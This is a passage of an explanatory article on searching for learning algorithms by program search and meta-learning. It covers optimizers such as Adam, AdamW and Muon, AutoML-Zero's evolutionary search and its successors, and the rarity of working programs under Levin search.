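# Automated discovery of compact learning algorithms by program search and meta-learning

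## What does it mean to search for a learning algorithm?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses experience to change a system so that it does better at some task. People designed nearly all the learning algorithms now in use, and many fit in a few lines of code. Because they are so short, a computer could plausibly search for new ones by generating candidate procedures, trying each on some learning problems, and keeping and varying the ones that work. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) dates this idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using evolutionary methods to obtain systems that learn how to learn. Bengio and colleagues soon looked for learning rules that a biological synapse could plausibly carry out.

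A learning algorithm includes the system's structure, its starting values, and its learning rule. Of most interest here is the learning rule, the procedure that changes the system's adjustable numbers in response to data or reward.

### Weights, loss and gradient

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The largest have more than a trillion. Training needs a measure of error called the loss, a single number that falls as the network's outputs get closer to the right ones. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise as that weight increased. Gradient descent moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

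A model with one weight, $\hat y = wx$, can illustrate a step of gradient descent. Suppose $w = 3$ and the only training example is $x = 2$, $y = 10$. The model predicts 6, so the loss, measured as squared error, is $(6-10)^2 = 16$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $2(wx-y)x = -16$, so increasing $w$ slightly lowers the loss. With a learning rate (which scales the step) of 0.05, the new weight is $3 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 3.8$. The prediction becomes 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ towards 5, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to $w = 7.8$ and raise the loss to 31.36.

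In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes its derivative with the chain rule. The program runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate values, then works back from the loss, reusing at each layer the results from the layer above. In a chain of two weights, $\hat y = w_2 w_1 x$, let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The derivative for $w_2$ is $e\,w_1x$ and the derivative for $w_1$ is $e\,w_2x$, so the program computes $e$ once and uses it twice. Kingma and Ba (2014) note in *Adam* that computing all the derivatives takes computation of the same order as evaluating the function. Estimating them instead by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take a billion runs for a billion weights.

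Computing the gradient on the whole data set at every step would be too slow, so practitioners use a small random batch of examples instead. This is called stochastic gradient descent, and its gradients are noisy.

### From gradient to update

The optimizer is the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Plain gradient descent is $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta g_t$. Momentum adds a memory of earlier gradients:

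$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta m_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, gradients that keep the same sign build up a step as much as ten times the size of the step from one gradient alone, while gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2,$$

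$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ corrects this. Kingma and Ba suggest $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so the weight in the example above would move from 3 to 3.001, even if the gradient were −1,600. Later, the step shrinks for weights whose recent gradients differ.

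AdamW is Adam with one term in a different place. Practitioners often add weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. The usual way had been to add $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient at the start, so that the pull went through Adam's division along with everything else. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that weights with large gradients then decay too little, and they moved the term to the end:

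$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\right).$$

This change reduced the error on image-recognition tests by 15% in relative terms. It was published nearly three years after Adam, even though Adam was already among the most popular optimizers. Evidently, a better rule can go undiscovered for some time even when it differs only slightly from a famous one.

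The sign update discards even more of the gradient's size: $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t)$. Every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, up or down. Adam often behaves similarly because $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is often near plus or minus one. Lion, an optimizer found by program search, is also a sign-based method.

*Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) gives a unified account of these rules. The "steepest" way down depends on how one measures the size of a step. If the limit is on the ordinary length of the step, the best direction is the negative gradient. If the limit is on the largest change to any single weight, the best step is a vector of signs. If the limit is on how far the update to a weight matrix can stretch any input vector, the best step is the one that Muon approximates.

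Muon is a human-designed optimizer from 2024. It treats the weights of a layer as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. Any matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and Muon replaces the momentum matrix with (roughly) the nearest one that stretches all directions equally, which is called orthogonalizing. If the momentum matrix had 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result would have 1 and 1 on its diagonal. A direction that barely appeared in the gradients therefore gets as large a step as the dominant one. Computing this exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five according to *NorMuon* (2025), which proposes a refinement. In *Muon optimizer*, the page that distributes the code, Jordan recommends Muon only for the matrices in the body of a network and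 AdamW for the other weights. DeepSeek divided the weights in much the same way for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a language model with 1.6 trillion weights.

### Two loops and four choices

A search for a learning rule has an inner loop, in which one system learns a task, and an outer loop, which judges the learning rule and changes it. Hospedales and colleagues write the pair as one optimization problem inside another. In slightly simplified form, with $\omega$ for whatever specifies the rule,

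$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega \sum_i L^{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, D_i^{\text{val}}\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta L^{\text{task}}\big(\theta,\, \omega,\, D_i^{\text{train}}\big).$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop, in which a system trains on the data of task $i$ under the rule $\omega$, which it cannot alter. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which adds up the trained systems' losses on unseen data and looks for the rule with the lowest total. Improving a learning rule in this way is called meta-learning. Hospedales and colleagues reserve the word mostly for methods that optimize an explicit objective from end to end. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) uses an older and wider definition by Schaul and Schmidhuber, which covers any method that uses experience to improve how a learner learns, including evolving programs.

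The formula also shows why such searches require so much computation. Evaluating a candidate even once takes a whole training run. If each run takes 10,000 steps, trying a million candidates once each takes ten billion steps.

*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the automated design of network structures, classifies searches by their space, their strategy and how they estimate performance. For learning rules, it helps to split performance estimation into the tasks and the score they produce, because the two go wrong in different ways. A search for a learning rule then involves four choices: the space, the strategy, the tasks and the score.

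The search space is the set of all rules that the search could produce. For example, *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (Finkelstein and Brum, 2026) allowed only formulas of a fixed depth, with ingredients taken from existing optimizers. The search also needs a way to propose candidates. It can draw them at random, mutate the best found so far, as evolution does, or have a language model write them. If $\omega$ is a list of continuous numbers, the search can also follow a gradient in the outer loop.

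Comparisons of human-designed optimizers suggest that choosing how to score a learning algorithm is difficult. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW from identical starting weights on two language models and two image classifiers. Muon won every primary comparison when both optimizers used the same amount of data. At equal training time, it still won on images but lost on language, because its matrix arithmetic took over half of the training time. On language, a search that scored candidates by data used would therefore pick a different winner from one that scored them by training time. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. With one setting picked at random from a fixed pool, its expected shortfall was 13.66%, compared with 7.52% for AdamW. Xu concludes from the wider literature that no replacement for AdamW is better in every context.

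Proxy tasks are small problems that a search uses to score its candidates in place of the large target problem. They can be far smaller than the target. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) developed an optimizer on images of 8 by 8 pixels and then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Their optimizer still worked well at that scale, but small tests can mislead. Xu describes a comparison of ten optimizers in which methods similar to Muon were up to 1.4 times as data-efficient on small models, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Rankings partway through training did not reliably predict the final order either, so stopping runs early to save money can favor the wrong optimizer. A search is meta-overfitting when its rule keeps improving on the proxy tasks but gets worse on larger or different ones. Meta-generalization is how well a rule works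 on tasks unlike those used in the search.

### Formulas and networks

Every update rule above is symbolic: a person can read it as a formula or a short program. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) observed that this held for all the gradient-based optimizers then in use. The alternative is a learned optimizer, a small neural network that takes in the recent gradients and puts out the change to make:

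$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - f(z_t, \phi).$$

Here $z_t$ is the information available at step $t$, such as current and past gradients, and $\phi$ is the small network's weights, which the outer loop must find. Usually the same small network computes the update for every weight of the large one.

The numbers in $\phi$ vary continuously, so the outer loop can improve them by gradient descent, whereas a search over formulas has to jump between discrete candidates. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, argue that direct search over formulas quickly becomes inefficient as the space of symbols grows. Learned optimizers are more flexible, but when used they need extra memory in proportion to the number of weights being trained, and their behavior is hard to interpret. To combine the advantages of both forms, Zheng and colleagues trained a neural optimizer on small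 digit-recognition networks, recorded its inputs and outputs, and evolved formulas to imitate it. One of the resulting formulas contains a step size that shrinks over time and a weighted sum over the last 20 gradients, which is a form of momentum, a known technique that the neural optimizer had rediscovered.

Both kinds of search change the learning rule itself. Hyperparameter tuning only adjusts the constants in a fixed rule, and architecture search changes the structure of the network but usually keeps the rule. For example, changing Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.99 is tuning, adding a layer to the network is architecture search, and replacing the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ with a sign function changes the learning rule. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Hospedales and colleagues count gradient-based tuning as meta-learning but exclude tuning by random trials.

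### How long is a learning rule?

A rule's compactness can be measured by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the rule down in a given language. Most of the difficulty with this measure comes from its dependence on the language.

A toy language might have 64 primitive operations (add, multiply, square root and so on) and 16 memory slots. Each instruction would use 6 bits to name an operation and 4 bits each for two inputs and an output, for a total of 18 bits. AdamW takes 20 instructions in this language: seven for the two running averages, six for the bias corrections and seven for the final update, including weight decay. That is 360 bits, excluding constants. A learned optimizer is much longer, since even a network with only 1,000 weights takes 16,000 bits at 16 bits per weight.

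Now suppose the language supplies $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ ready-made. AdamW then needs only its last seven instructions, or 126 bits, and the number of programs of the relevant length falls by a factor of about $10^{70}$. Finkelstein and Brum similarly included momentum and moment estimates among the ingredients of their search. In 25 of 30 small test cases, they found a formula that beat the best tuned standard optimizer, though the winning formulas did not all share one form. However, the search started with much of what the inventors of Adam had to think of. Zheng and colleagues likewise chose several of their operators because Adam and momentum use them.

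Even the 360-bit description relies on a language that supplies the gradient. In a language that doesn't, the program would also have to spell out backpropagation. *AutoML-Zero* (Real and Liang, 2020), which searched without a supplied gradient, compares the difference to building a house from bricks instead of prefabricated rooms. At the other extreme, Jordan's page shows how to set up Muon with a single call, and PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, now includes Muon. That call contains the name of the rule, and the rule itself is in the library. Anyone who claims that a search found a rule of a certain number of lines has to count the code those lines call, or at least state what the language provided.

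The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes this length by at most a constant, the size of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant hardly matters for a long text, but the translator may well be longer than a rule of a few hundred bits.

A short description also doesn't make a rule easy to find. A blind guess would match the exact 360 bits of AdamW with a probability of about one in $10^{108}$. A search may have much better odds, because a great many other programs may also do the job and because it can build on partial successes, but how much these two facts help has to be measured.

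Evolution by natural selection is a search with the same two loops. An animal learns during its life, and selection across generations changes the inherited machinery its descendants learn with. Evolution had no calculus or software library, yet it found instructions for building brains that learn, and those instructions fit in a genome. What can we learn about how hard such rules are to find from machine searches that also work by trial and selection?

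## Can evolution build a learning algorithm from an empty program?

In 2019 a team at Google ran evolutionary searches that began with empty programs. After five days, the most successful search had produced a short program that learned to tell two kinds of image apart slightly more accurately than a small neural network trained by gradient descent. The system, AutoML-Zero, searched for a whole learning algorithm at once, not just a learning rule. Real and Liang presented it at a machine learning conference in 2020.

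Earlier searches had covered less. Real and Liang recount that in 1991 David Chalmers fixed the form of the learning rule as a weighted sum of signals available at a connection, and used a genetic algorithm only to choose the coefficients. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues evolved the formula itself out of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, for a network of four neurons. In 2017 Bello and colleagues searched for optimizers for modern networks, but their building blocks included hand-tuned steps such as clipping a value at 0.00001. The 1994 and 2017 searches both assumed a neural network and a backward pass that supplied its gradients, while AutoML-Zero assumed neither.

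### Three functions and a small memory

Every candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and can set starting values in memory. Predict runs on an example's input and must write its answer to a particular memory slot. Learn runs after Predict, can read the correct label, and can change anything in memory.

The memory has numbered slots for scalars (single numbers), vectors and matrices. If an example consists of 16 numbers, every vector has 16 entries and every matrix is 16 by 16. All slots start at zero and keep their contents for the whole evaluation, so a program can carry information over from one example to the next. For each training example, a fixed outer program copies the input into memory, runs Predict, adds the label and runs Learn. It then runs Predict alone on validation examples and measures the accuracy. If a candidate is evaluated on several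 tasks, its score is the median accuracy.

The list of primitive operations has 65 entries. Real and Liang chose them by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus, so the list includes arithmetic, trigonometry, logarithms, vectors and matrices, averages and random numbers, but not derivatives.

The outer program still gives an empty candidate some help. It loops over the examples, alternates between predicting and learning, and supplies the label. On two-class tasks it also turns the candidate's output $o$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-o})$, before Learn runs. The usual loss for such tasks has the derivative $p - y$ with respect to $o$, where $y$ is the label, so Learn can compute the exact gradient at the output with a single subtraction. Evolution then only has to find how to turn that gradient into weight updates.

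### One cycle of regularized evolution

The search method came from work on network structures, where *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) had used it. It keeps a population of fixed size, between 100 and 1,000 programs in most of these experiments. Each cycle, it removes the oldest program, draws ten others at random, and copies the one with the best score. It usually mutates the copy, then scores it and adds it to the population. In a population of 100, the best program has about a one in ten chance of being drawn each cycle and stays for 100 cycles, so it is copied roughly ten times before it is removed.

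Removing the oldest program instead of the worst limits the effect of noisy scores, though even the best program is eventually removed. If only the worst were removed, a program with a lucky score could stay for the whole search and fill the population with mediocre descendants. With removal by age, a line of descent lasts only if its members keep scoring well. *Lessons from the Clustering Analysis of a Search Space* (2021) notes that the method's inventors likened this to regularization, which means measures that stop a model from fitting noise in its data. The 2018 paper compared the two methods in five settings. In the two settings with larger search spaces, every run that removed the oldest beat every run that removed the worst.

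AutoML-Zero picks among three kinds of mutation with equal probability:

- It inserts a random instruction or deletes an existing one. Deletion is twice as likely, which keeps programs from growing without limit.
- It replaces every instruction in one of the three functions with random ones.
- It changes one argument of one instruction, such as the slot from which the instruction reads. If the argument is a constant, it multiplies the constant by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and flips the sign one time in ten.

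Many mutations have no effect, for example when a new instruction writes to a slot that no other instruction reads. To avoid scoring the same behavior twice, the search first runs each candidate on ten fixed training examples and ten validation examples. It truncates the 20 predictions and condenses them into one number, called a fingerprint. If a table of up to 100,000 earlier fingerprints contains a match, the candidate receives the stored score. The duplicate still joins the population, because an instruction that has no effect now may become useful after a further mutation. This check made the search four times as fast.

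A further fivefold gain came from hurdles, which stop a candidate's training early if its accuracy falls below the cutoff for the top quarter of the current population. The search also gives the minimum score to programs that produce infinite or undefined numbers or take more than four times as long as a plain neural network. With these measures and very small tasks, one processor core could evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second.

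The large experiments used many cores, each running a process with its own population. At intervals, each process sent 50 programs to a central server and received 50 others, drawn at random from all the processes. Real and Liang call this migration. In a smaller version of the search with 1,000 processes, migration, duplicate detection, hurdles and a second data set together raised the best program's accuracy on unseen tasks, averaged over runs, from 70.3% to 73.8%. Crossover, which combines the code of two parents, did not help in preliminary trials.

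### Backpropagation in a restricted space

In AutoML-Zero's best-known result, evolution rediscovered backpropagation. This happened in a separate experiment that did not start from empty programs and used a far smaller search space.

The tasks were regression problems with eight input numbers. A "teacher" network with random weights produced the labels by the formula $y = c \cdot \max(0, Mx)$, where $M$ is an 8 by 8 matrix and $c$ a vector. A two-layer network could therefore solve every task. The search could use only the operations needed to run and train such a network, with three in Setup, three in Predict and eight in Learn. Real and Liang also fixed the lengths of the functions at 21, 3 and 9 instructions and filled the first population with random instructions. Evolution had to find the operation for each instruction, the slots it uses, and the constants.

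When the search scored candidates on a single task, the winning program computed the teacher's formula exactly, with the teacher's weights written in as constants. A program gains nothing by learning if there is only one thing to know. With as many as 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, no set of constants fits them all. The search then produced a program that finds the weights from the examples. Here it is in ordinary notation, with $W$ for the first layer's weights and $u$ for the second layer's:

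| Function | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | $W \leftarrow$ random numbers of about $10^{-8}$ | Starting weights, first layer |
| Setup | $\eta \leftarrow 4.1$ | Learning rate |
| Setup | $u \leftarrow$ random numbers around −0.033 | Starting weights, second layer |
| Predict | $z \leftarrow Wx$ | Weighted sums of the inputs |
| Predict | $h \leftarrow \max(0, z)$ | Sets negative sums to zero |
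| Predict | $\hat y \leftarrow h \cdot u$ | Prediction |
| Learn | $q_i \leftarrow 1$ if $z_i > 0$, otherwise 0 | Marks the active units |
| Learn | $e \leftarrow y - \hat y$ | Error |
| Learn | $r \leftarrow \eta e$ | Error times learning rate |
| Learn | $d \leftarrow r\,q$ | Change to the second layer |
| Learn | $b_i \leftarrow d_i u_i$ | Error carried back to each unit |
| Learn | $G \leftarrow b\,x^\top$ | Change to the first layer |
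| Learn | $W \leftarrow W + G$ | Updates the first layer |
| Learn | $u \leftarrow u + d$ | Updates the second layer |

The first layer's update is exactly the gradient descent step. For a loss of $\tfrac12(y-\hat y)^2$, the chain rule gives $-e\,u_i q_i x_j$ as the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$, and the program adds $\eta\, e\,u_i q_i x_j$ to that weight. The update correctly uses the old value of $u$ because the line that changes $u$ comes last.

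The update for the second layer is approximate. The derivative for $u_i$ is $-e h_i$, so the change should be proportional to the unit's activation $h_i$. The program instead uses $q_i$, which is 1 for any active unit. Suppose the error is 1, the learning rate 0.1 and a unit's activation 0.5. Gradient descent would add 0.05 to that unit's output weight, but the evolved program adds 0.1, and would add the same amount if the activation were 5. The change is always in the correct direction but usually the wrong size. Real and Liang mark this line as approximate in their comments on the code.

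The search did rediscover how to pass an error back through a layer, but under favorable conditions. The researchers knew that a solution existed, supplied exactly the right operations, and set the program's length to fit. They also report only one experiment, which is too few to estimate how often such a search would succeed.

### From empty programs to image classification

The main experiment removed most of this help. Every population started with empty programs. These could vary in length, up to 21 instructions for Setup, 21 for Predict and 45 for Learn. Predict and Learn each had 58 operations available, and the memory held 8 scalars, 14 vectors and 3 matrices. The search ran on 10,000 processes for five days, or about 137 years of work for one processor core.

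Each task was to distinguish two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The search used a random matrix to compress each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, so the proxy tasks took little compute. Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, Real and Liang used 36 for the search and kept nine for choosing among the finished programs. Half of the processes worked on handwritten digits instead, to keep the programs diverse.

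An empty program gives every image the same answer, so it is right about half the time. Real and Liang wrote in a blog post about the project that the earliest improvements were linear models with fixed weights. Stochastic gradient descent came later and was faulty at first. One program from this stage had a linear model and a recognizable update, but it had no learning rate and compared the label with the prediction divided by 1.3. Later mutations repaired such faults. Unlike blind sampling, evolution could build on each partial success. This matters because even for trivial tasks, a good program can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$.

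Real and Liang ran the experiment 20 times. In 13 of the runs, the resulting program was more accurate on the nine unseen pairs than a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. They then tested the best program on the original images with all 3,072 numbers. The constants in a learning algorithm usually have to change with the size of the input, so they tuned the program's three constants by random trials. They used as much computation to tune the two human-designed competitors as they had used to discover and tune the evolved program. They also repeated the comparison on pairs of classes from three other data sets.

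| Data set (two classes at a time) | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

On CIFAR-10 the evolved program made about a tenth fewer errors than the network. The difference is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was under 0.2 points. The search never used the test images, and the program also won on three data sets that were not used to evolve it, so the result isn't due to meta-overfitting. But the competitors were simple. The search space could not express convolution, the standard way of processing images, and the program would have lost badly to a good image classifier from 2020.

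### Inside the best program

The best program has no hidden layer. With $x$ for the image and $n$ for a vector of random noise, it computes

$$a = x + n, \qquad b = x - n, \qquad o = b^\top W a.$$

Without the noise, the program computes $x^\top W x$. This is a bilinear model, which multiplies every input number by every other one and gives each product its own weight. Suppose each of two inputs is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer depends on whether they agree. No weighted sum of the two inputs can express this, but their product does, since it is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. A two-layer network can also represent such combinations, but it is more complex.

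The program learns by gradient descent on $W$, with a normalized gradient. The gradient here is the error $\delta = y - p$ times the matrix $b a^\top$, and the program divides by a measure of that matrix's length:

$$\Delta W = \delta\,\frac{b\,a^\top}{\lVert b\,x^\top \rVert}.$$

Real and Liang describe the result as a vector of length one, but in their printed code the error stays outside the division, so the step's length is about the size of the error. The division removes the influence of the size of the inputs, so an image with extreme values no longer causes an extreme step.

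To classify new images, the program uses the sum of its weight matrices from all the training steps instead of its latest weights. Each step responds to only one example, so the weights fluctuate, and adding up thousands of versions cancels much of the fluctuation. Human designers had long averaged weights for this purpose. A sum works equally well here because dividing the output by a positive number doesn't change the predicted class.

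The search space has no instruction for checking whether training is over, so the program needs another way to switch from the ordinary weights to the accumulated ones. The last line of Predict overwrites the working weights with the accumulated ones. During training, Learn runs next and puts the ordinary weights back, so the overwriting has no effect. During validation, Learn never runs, so Predict uses the accumulated weights from the second image onwards.

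The noise is a vector of random numbers between 0.0024 and 0.67, which Learn redraws after every training example. Real and Liang suspect it acts as a regularizer.

To find out which of these features mattered, they removed each one, retuned the constants and measured how much validation accuracy fell. It fell by 4.11 percentage points without weight accumulation, 1.46 without the bilinear form, 1.20 without normalization and only 0.16 without the noise. They also added each feature to simpler algorithms and found that all four helped.

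The evolved program beat the two-layer network by 1.84 points on CIFAR-10, but accumulating the weights contributed more than twice that margin. With the same technique, the network might have matched or beaten the program. The bilinear model is therefore a smaller achievement than the search itself, which assembled several techniques that experts had found useful without any built-in knowledge of machine learning. Real and Liang wrote in 2020 that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

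### Different tasks lead to different algorithms

In a third set of experiments, Real and Liang changed the tasks to see whether the programs would change accordingly. To save time, they used a warm start, filling the populations with the two-layer network from the backpropagation experiment. They ran each condition and its control 30 times.

With only 80 training examples, repeated 100 times, 8 of the 30 runs evolved a "noisy ReLU", which adds random noise to the sums $z$ before setting the negative ones to zero. Such noise makes it harder for a network to memorize its few examples. In the control, with 800 examples, none of the 30 runs evolved it.

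When training was short, with 800 examples repeated 10 times, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time. With 100 repetitions, only 3 of 30 did. Taking large steps at the start and small ones at the end is a standard way to train quickly. One evolved program does this in an unusual way, by replacing the learning rate with its own arctangent after every example. The arctangent of a small positive number is slightly smaller than the number, so the rate falls from 0.37 to 0.354 after one example, to about 0.04 after 1,000 and to about 0.014 after all 8,000.

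The last condition used all ten classes at once. The learning rate came to depend on the average of the weights in 24 of 30 runs, and in none of the control runs. One program used the sine of that average's absolute value as its learning rate. Real and Liang do not know why this helps.

This is some of the most convincing evidence in the paper because the controls show that the features arose in response to the tasks rather than by chance. Choosing the tasks is therefore a way to steer such a search, but it can also lead to meta-overfitting. A single run is unreliable, since 22 of 30 runs did not evolve the noisy ReLU even under the conditions that favored it.

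### Limits of the space and the need for human help

Some limits come from the way AutoML-Zero represents programs. The three functions can't contain loops or call other functions, so evolution would have to discover each layer of a deep network separately, even if all the layers were the same. The outer program presents one example at a time, which rules out techniques that compare the examples in a batch, such as batch normalization, then a standard component of image classifiers.

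Evolved programs also contained hidden references to the small proxy tasks on which they had evolved. A program might use the length of some vector as its learning rate because that length happened to suit the proxy tasks. On larger images the length is different, and accuracy can collapse. Tuning the program's constants doesn't fix this, since the learning rate isn't one of them. Real and Liang had to find such lines by reading the code, and replaced them with constants that they could tune. They seem to have done this in the best program, which multiplies the weights by their own standard deviation in its raw form and by a constant of 0.0018 in the cleaned-up version.

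The raw code was also hard to read. An automatic analysis could delete instructions that never affected the prediction. For the rest, Real and Liang removed pieces by hand, tested whether accuracy suffered, and rearranged what was left. One line they removed took the sine of the error, and removing it made no significant difference to accuracy. In the adaptation experiments, they looked for code that had reappeared in independent runs, assuming that evolution would not repeat a useless pattern so often. The search ran without human guidance, but experts had to turn its output into an algorithm that works on full-size images and that a person can understand.

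### Faster searches and wider spaces

AutoML-Zero won a Humies award, which recognizes results of evolutionary computation that compete with human work. Its direct successors, most of them from overlapping teams at Google, tried to speed up the search or extend what it could express.

Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, tested duplicate detection on four kinds of search, including AutoML-Zero with its search space unchanged. In every experiment, more than half of the candidates behaved identically to earlier ones. Reusing stored scores for these duplicates made the searches between 2 and 10 times as fast, with final results at least as good. The group, which included Real and Liang, also noted that the 2020 paper could not properly credit duplicate detection with the better final results because, unlike the new experiments,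 it had not controlled for overfitting. They also explained that a fingerprint needs validation examples as well as training examples because some code, such as the trick for switching weights, cancels itself out during training and shows its effect only afterwards.

Regularized evolution removes programs by age, which protects the search from lucky scores, but a lucky score stored in the table can remain there and pass to every later duplicate. Gillard and colleagues found that moderate noise did not cancel the benefit of storing scores, and they suggest averaging repeated evaluations of the same behavior instead of storing only the first.

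*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoRobotics-Zero, which evolves robot-control programs in a wider search space. The programs receive neither labels nor rewards while they run, so they have to detect changes from sensor readings alone. A program can contain up to six additional evolved functions, each of which runs only if one number in memory is smaller than another. Crossover can swap these functions between two parents. The memory also has integer slots, which a program can use to select single entries of a vector.

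The main task was to keep a simulated four-legged robot walking after all the joints of one randomly chosen leg went limp. The best evolved program kept the robot from falling whichever leg failed, although the robot had trouble moving forward when the front left leg failed. The program scored 570 during the search, compared with 360 for the better of two neural network controllers with a limit of one million trials. It fits in fewer than 40 lines and has 608 parameters, whereas the networks had over 2,500 and over 9,000. The program reduces 37 sensor readings to one number and compares it with two thresholds that rise and fall in a steady rhythm. A broken leg disturbs the resulting pattern, and Kelly and colleagues think this disturbance triggers the change of gait.

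Even so, the search rarely succeeded. It took 20 repetitions to find a controller that walked smoothly and could cope with the loss of any leg, and only runs with the additional functions found one. The search did not need those functions for a simpler task, balancing a pole while the physics changes. One program for that task has four lines of calculation and amounts to a generalized form of a standard engineering controller. Evolved programs did better than a neural network with memory when the physics changed suddenly, but when it changed gradually, the best network did at least as well on every version of the task.

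These programs learn in a narrower sense than those of AutoML-Zero. Evolution sets their starting values for one robot or pole, and they adjust their behavior within an episode of several seconds. They could not learn a different skill from a new data set. The work does show that the same kind of search can find conditional functions, one of the things missing from AutoML-Zero.

Regularized evolution mutates programs at random, and most mutations in these spaces make a program much worse. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Evolution with Binary Discriminators for ML Program Search*, trained a neural network during the search to predict whether a mutated program would beat its parent. If the network predicts that it won't, the search discards the mutation without testing it, picks a new parent and tries again. In a search for optimizers that started from AdamW, this method needed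 10,000 candidates to reach a level that ordinary evolution reached after 37,000. In a search for reinforcement learning rules, it cut the computation to a quarter. Co-Reyes and colleagues did not test the method on AutoML-Zero's own space, where the search starts from an empty program and good programs are even harder to find.

Later work continued to use regularized evolution. The search that found Lion, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), also selects parents by tournament, but it starts from AdamW instead of an empty program. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later changed the source of the mutations by having a language model write the candidate programs. *RecRSI* (2026) places AutoML-Zero at the beginning of a line of work that led to both systems.

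## How rare are working learning algorithms among all possible programs?

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so even a short program can be very hard to find. In the toy language described earlier, where each instruction takes 18 bits, there are about 262,000 programs of one instruction, 69 billion of two and 18 quadrillion of three. A processor core that tests 10,000 programs a second, AutoML-Zero's top speed, would take 26 seconds to test every one-instruction program, 80 days to test every two-instruction program and 57,000 years to test every three-instruction program. The best program AutoML-Zero evolved has 16 instructions.

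How long a search takes depends on the density of solutions, which is the share of programs in the search space that reach a given level of performance. It also depends on whether the search can do better than sampling programs at random.

### Trying every program

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, finds any program whose answer is easy to check. It works in rounds, each with a budget of $T$ steps. In each round, it runs every program of $l$ bits for up to $2^{-l}T$ steps, so each additional bit halves a program's time. If none solves the problem, it doubles $T$ and starts again. In a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, the shares $2^{-l}$ add up to at most one, so a round takes no more than $T$ steps.

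Suppose that a program of $l$ bits solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time to check its answer. It finishes in the first round whose budget reaches $2^l t$. The earlier rounds and the doubling only add a small constant factor, so

$$\text{total time} \approx 2^{l} \times t.$$

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the multiplier for one version as $2^{l+1}$. *The New AI* states the bound more generally as $t/P$, where $P$ is the probability the searcher assigned to the program in advance.

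The multiplier doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and in this sense Levin search is as fast as the best program. But the multiplier can be enormous. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps would take about a billion steps to find, or about a second on a computer that executes a billion steps a second. On the same computer, a 64-bit program with the same running time would take over half a million years to find. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* replaces the multiplier with a small one, but requires a search through mathematical proofs that may itself take impossibly long.

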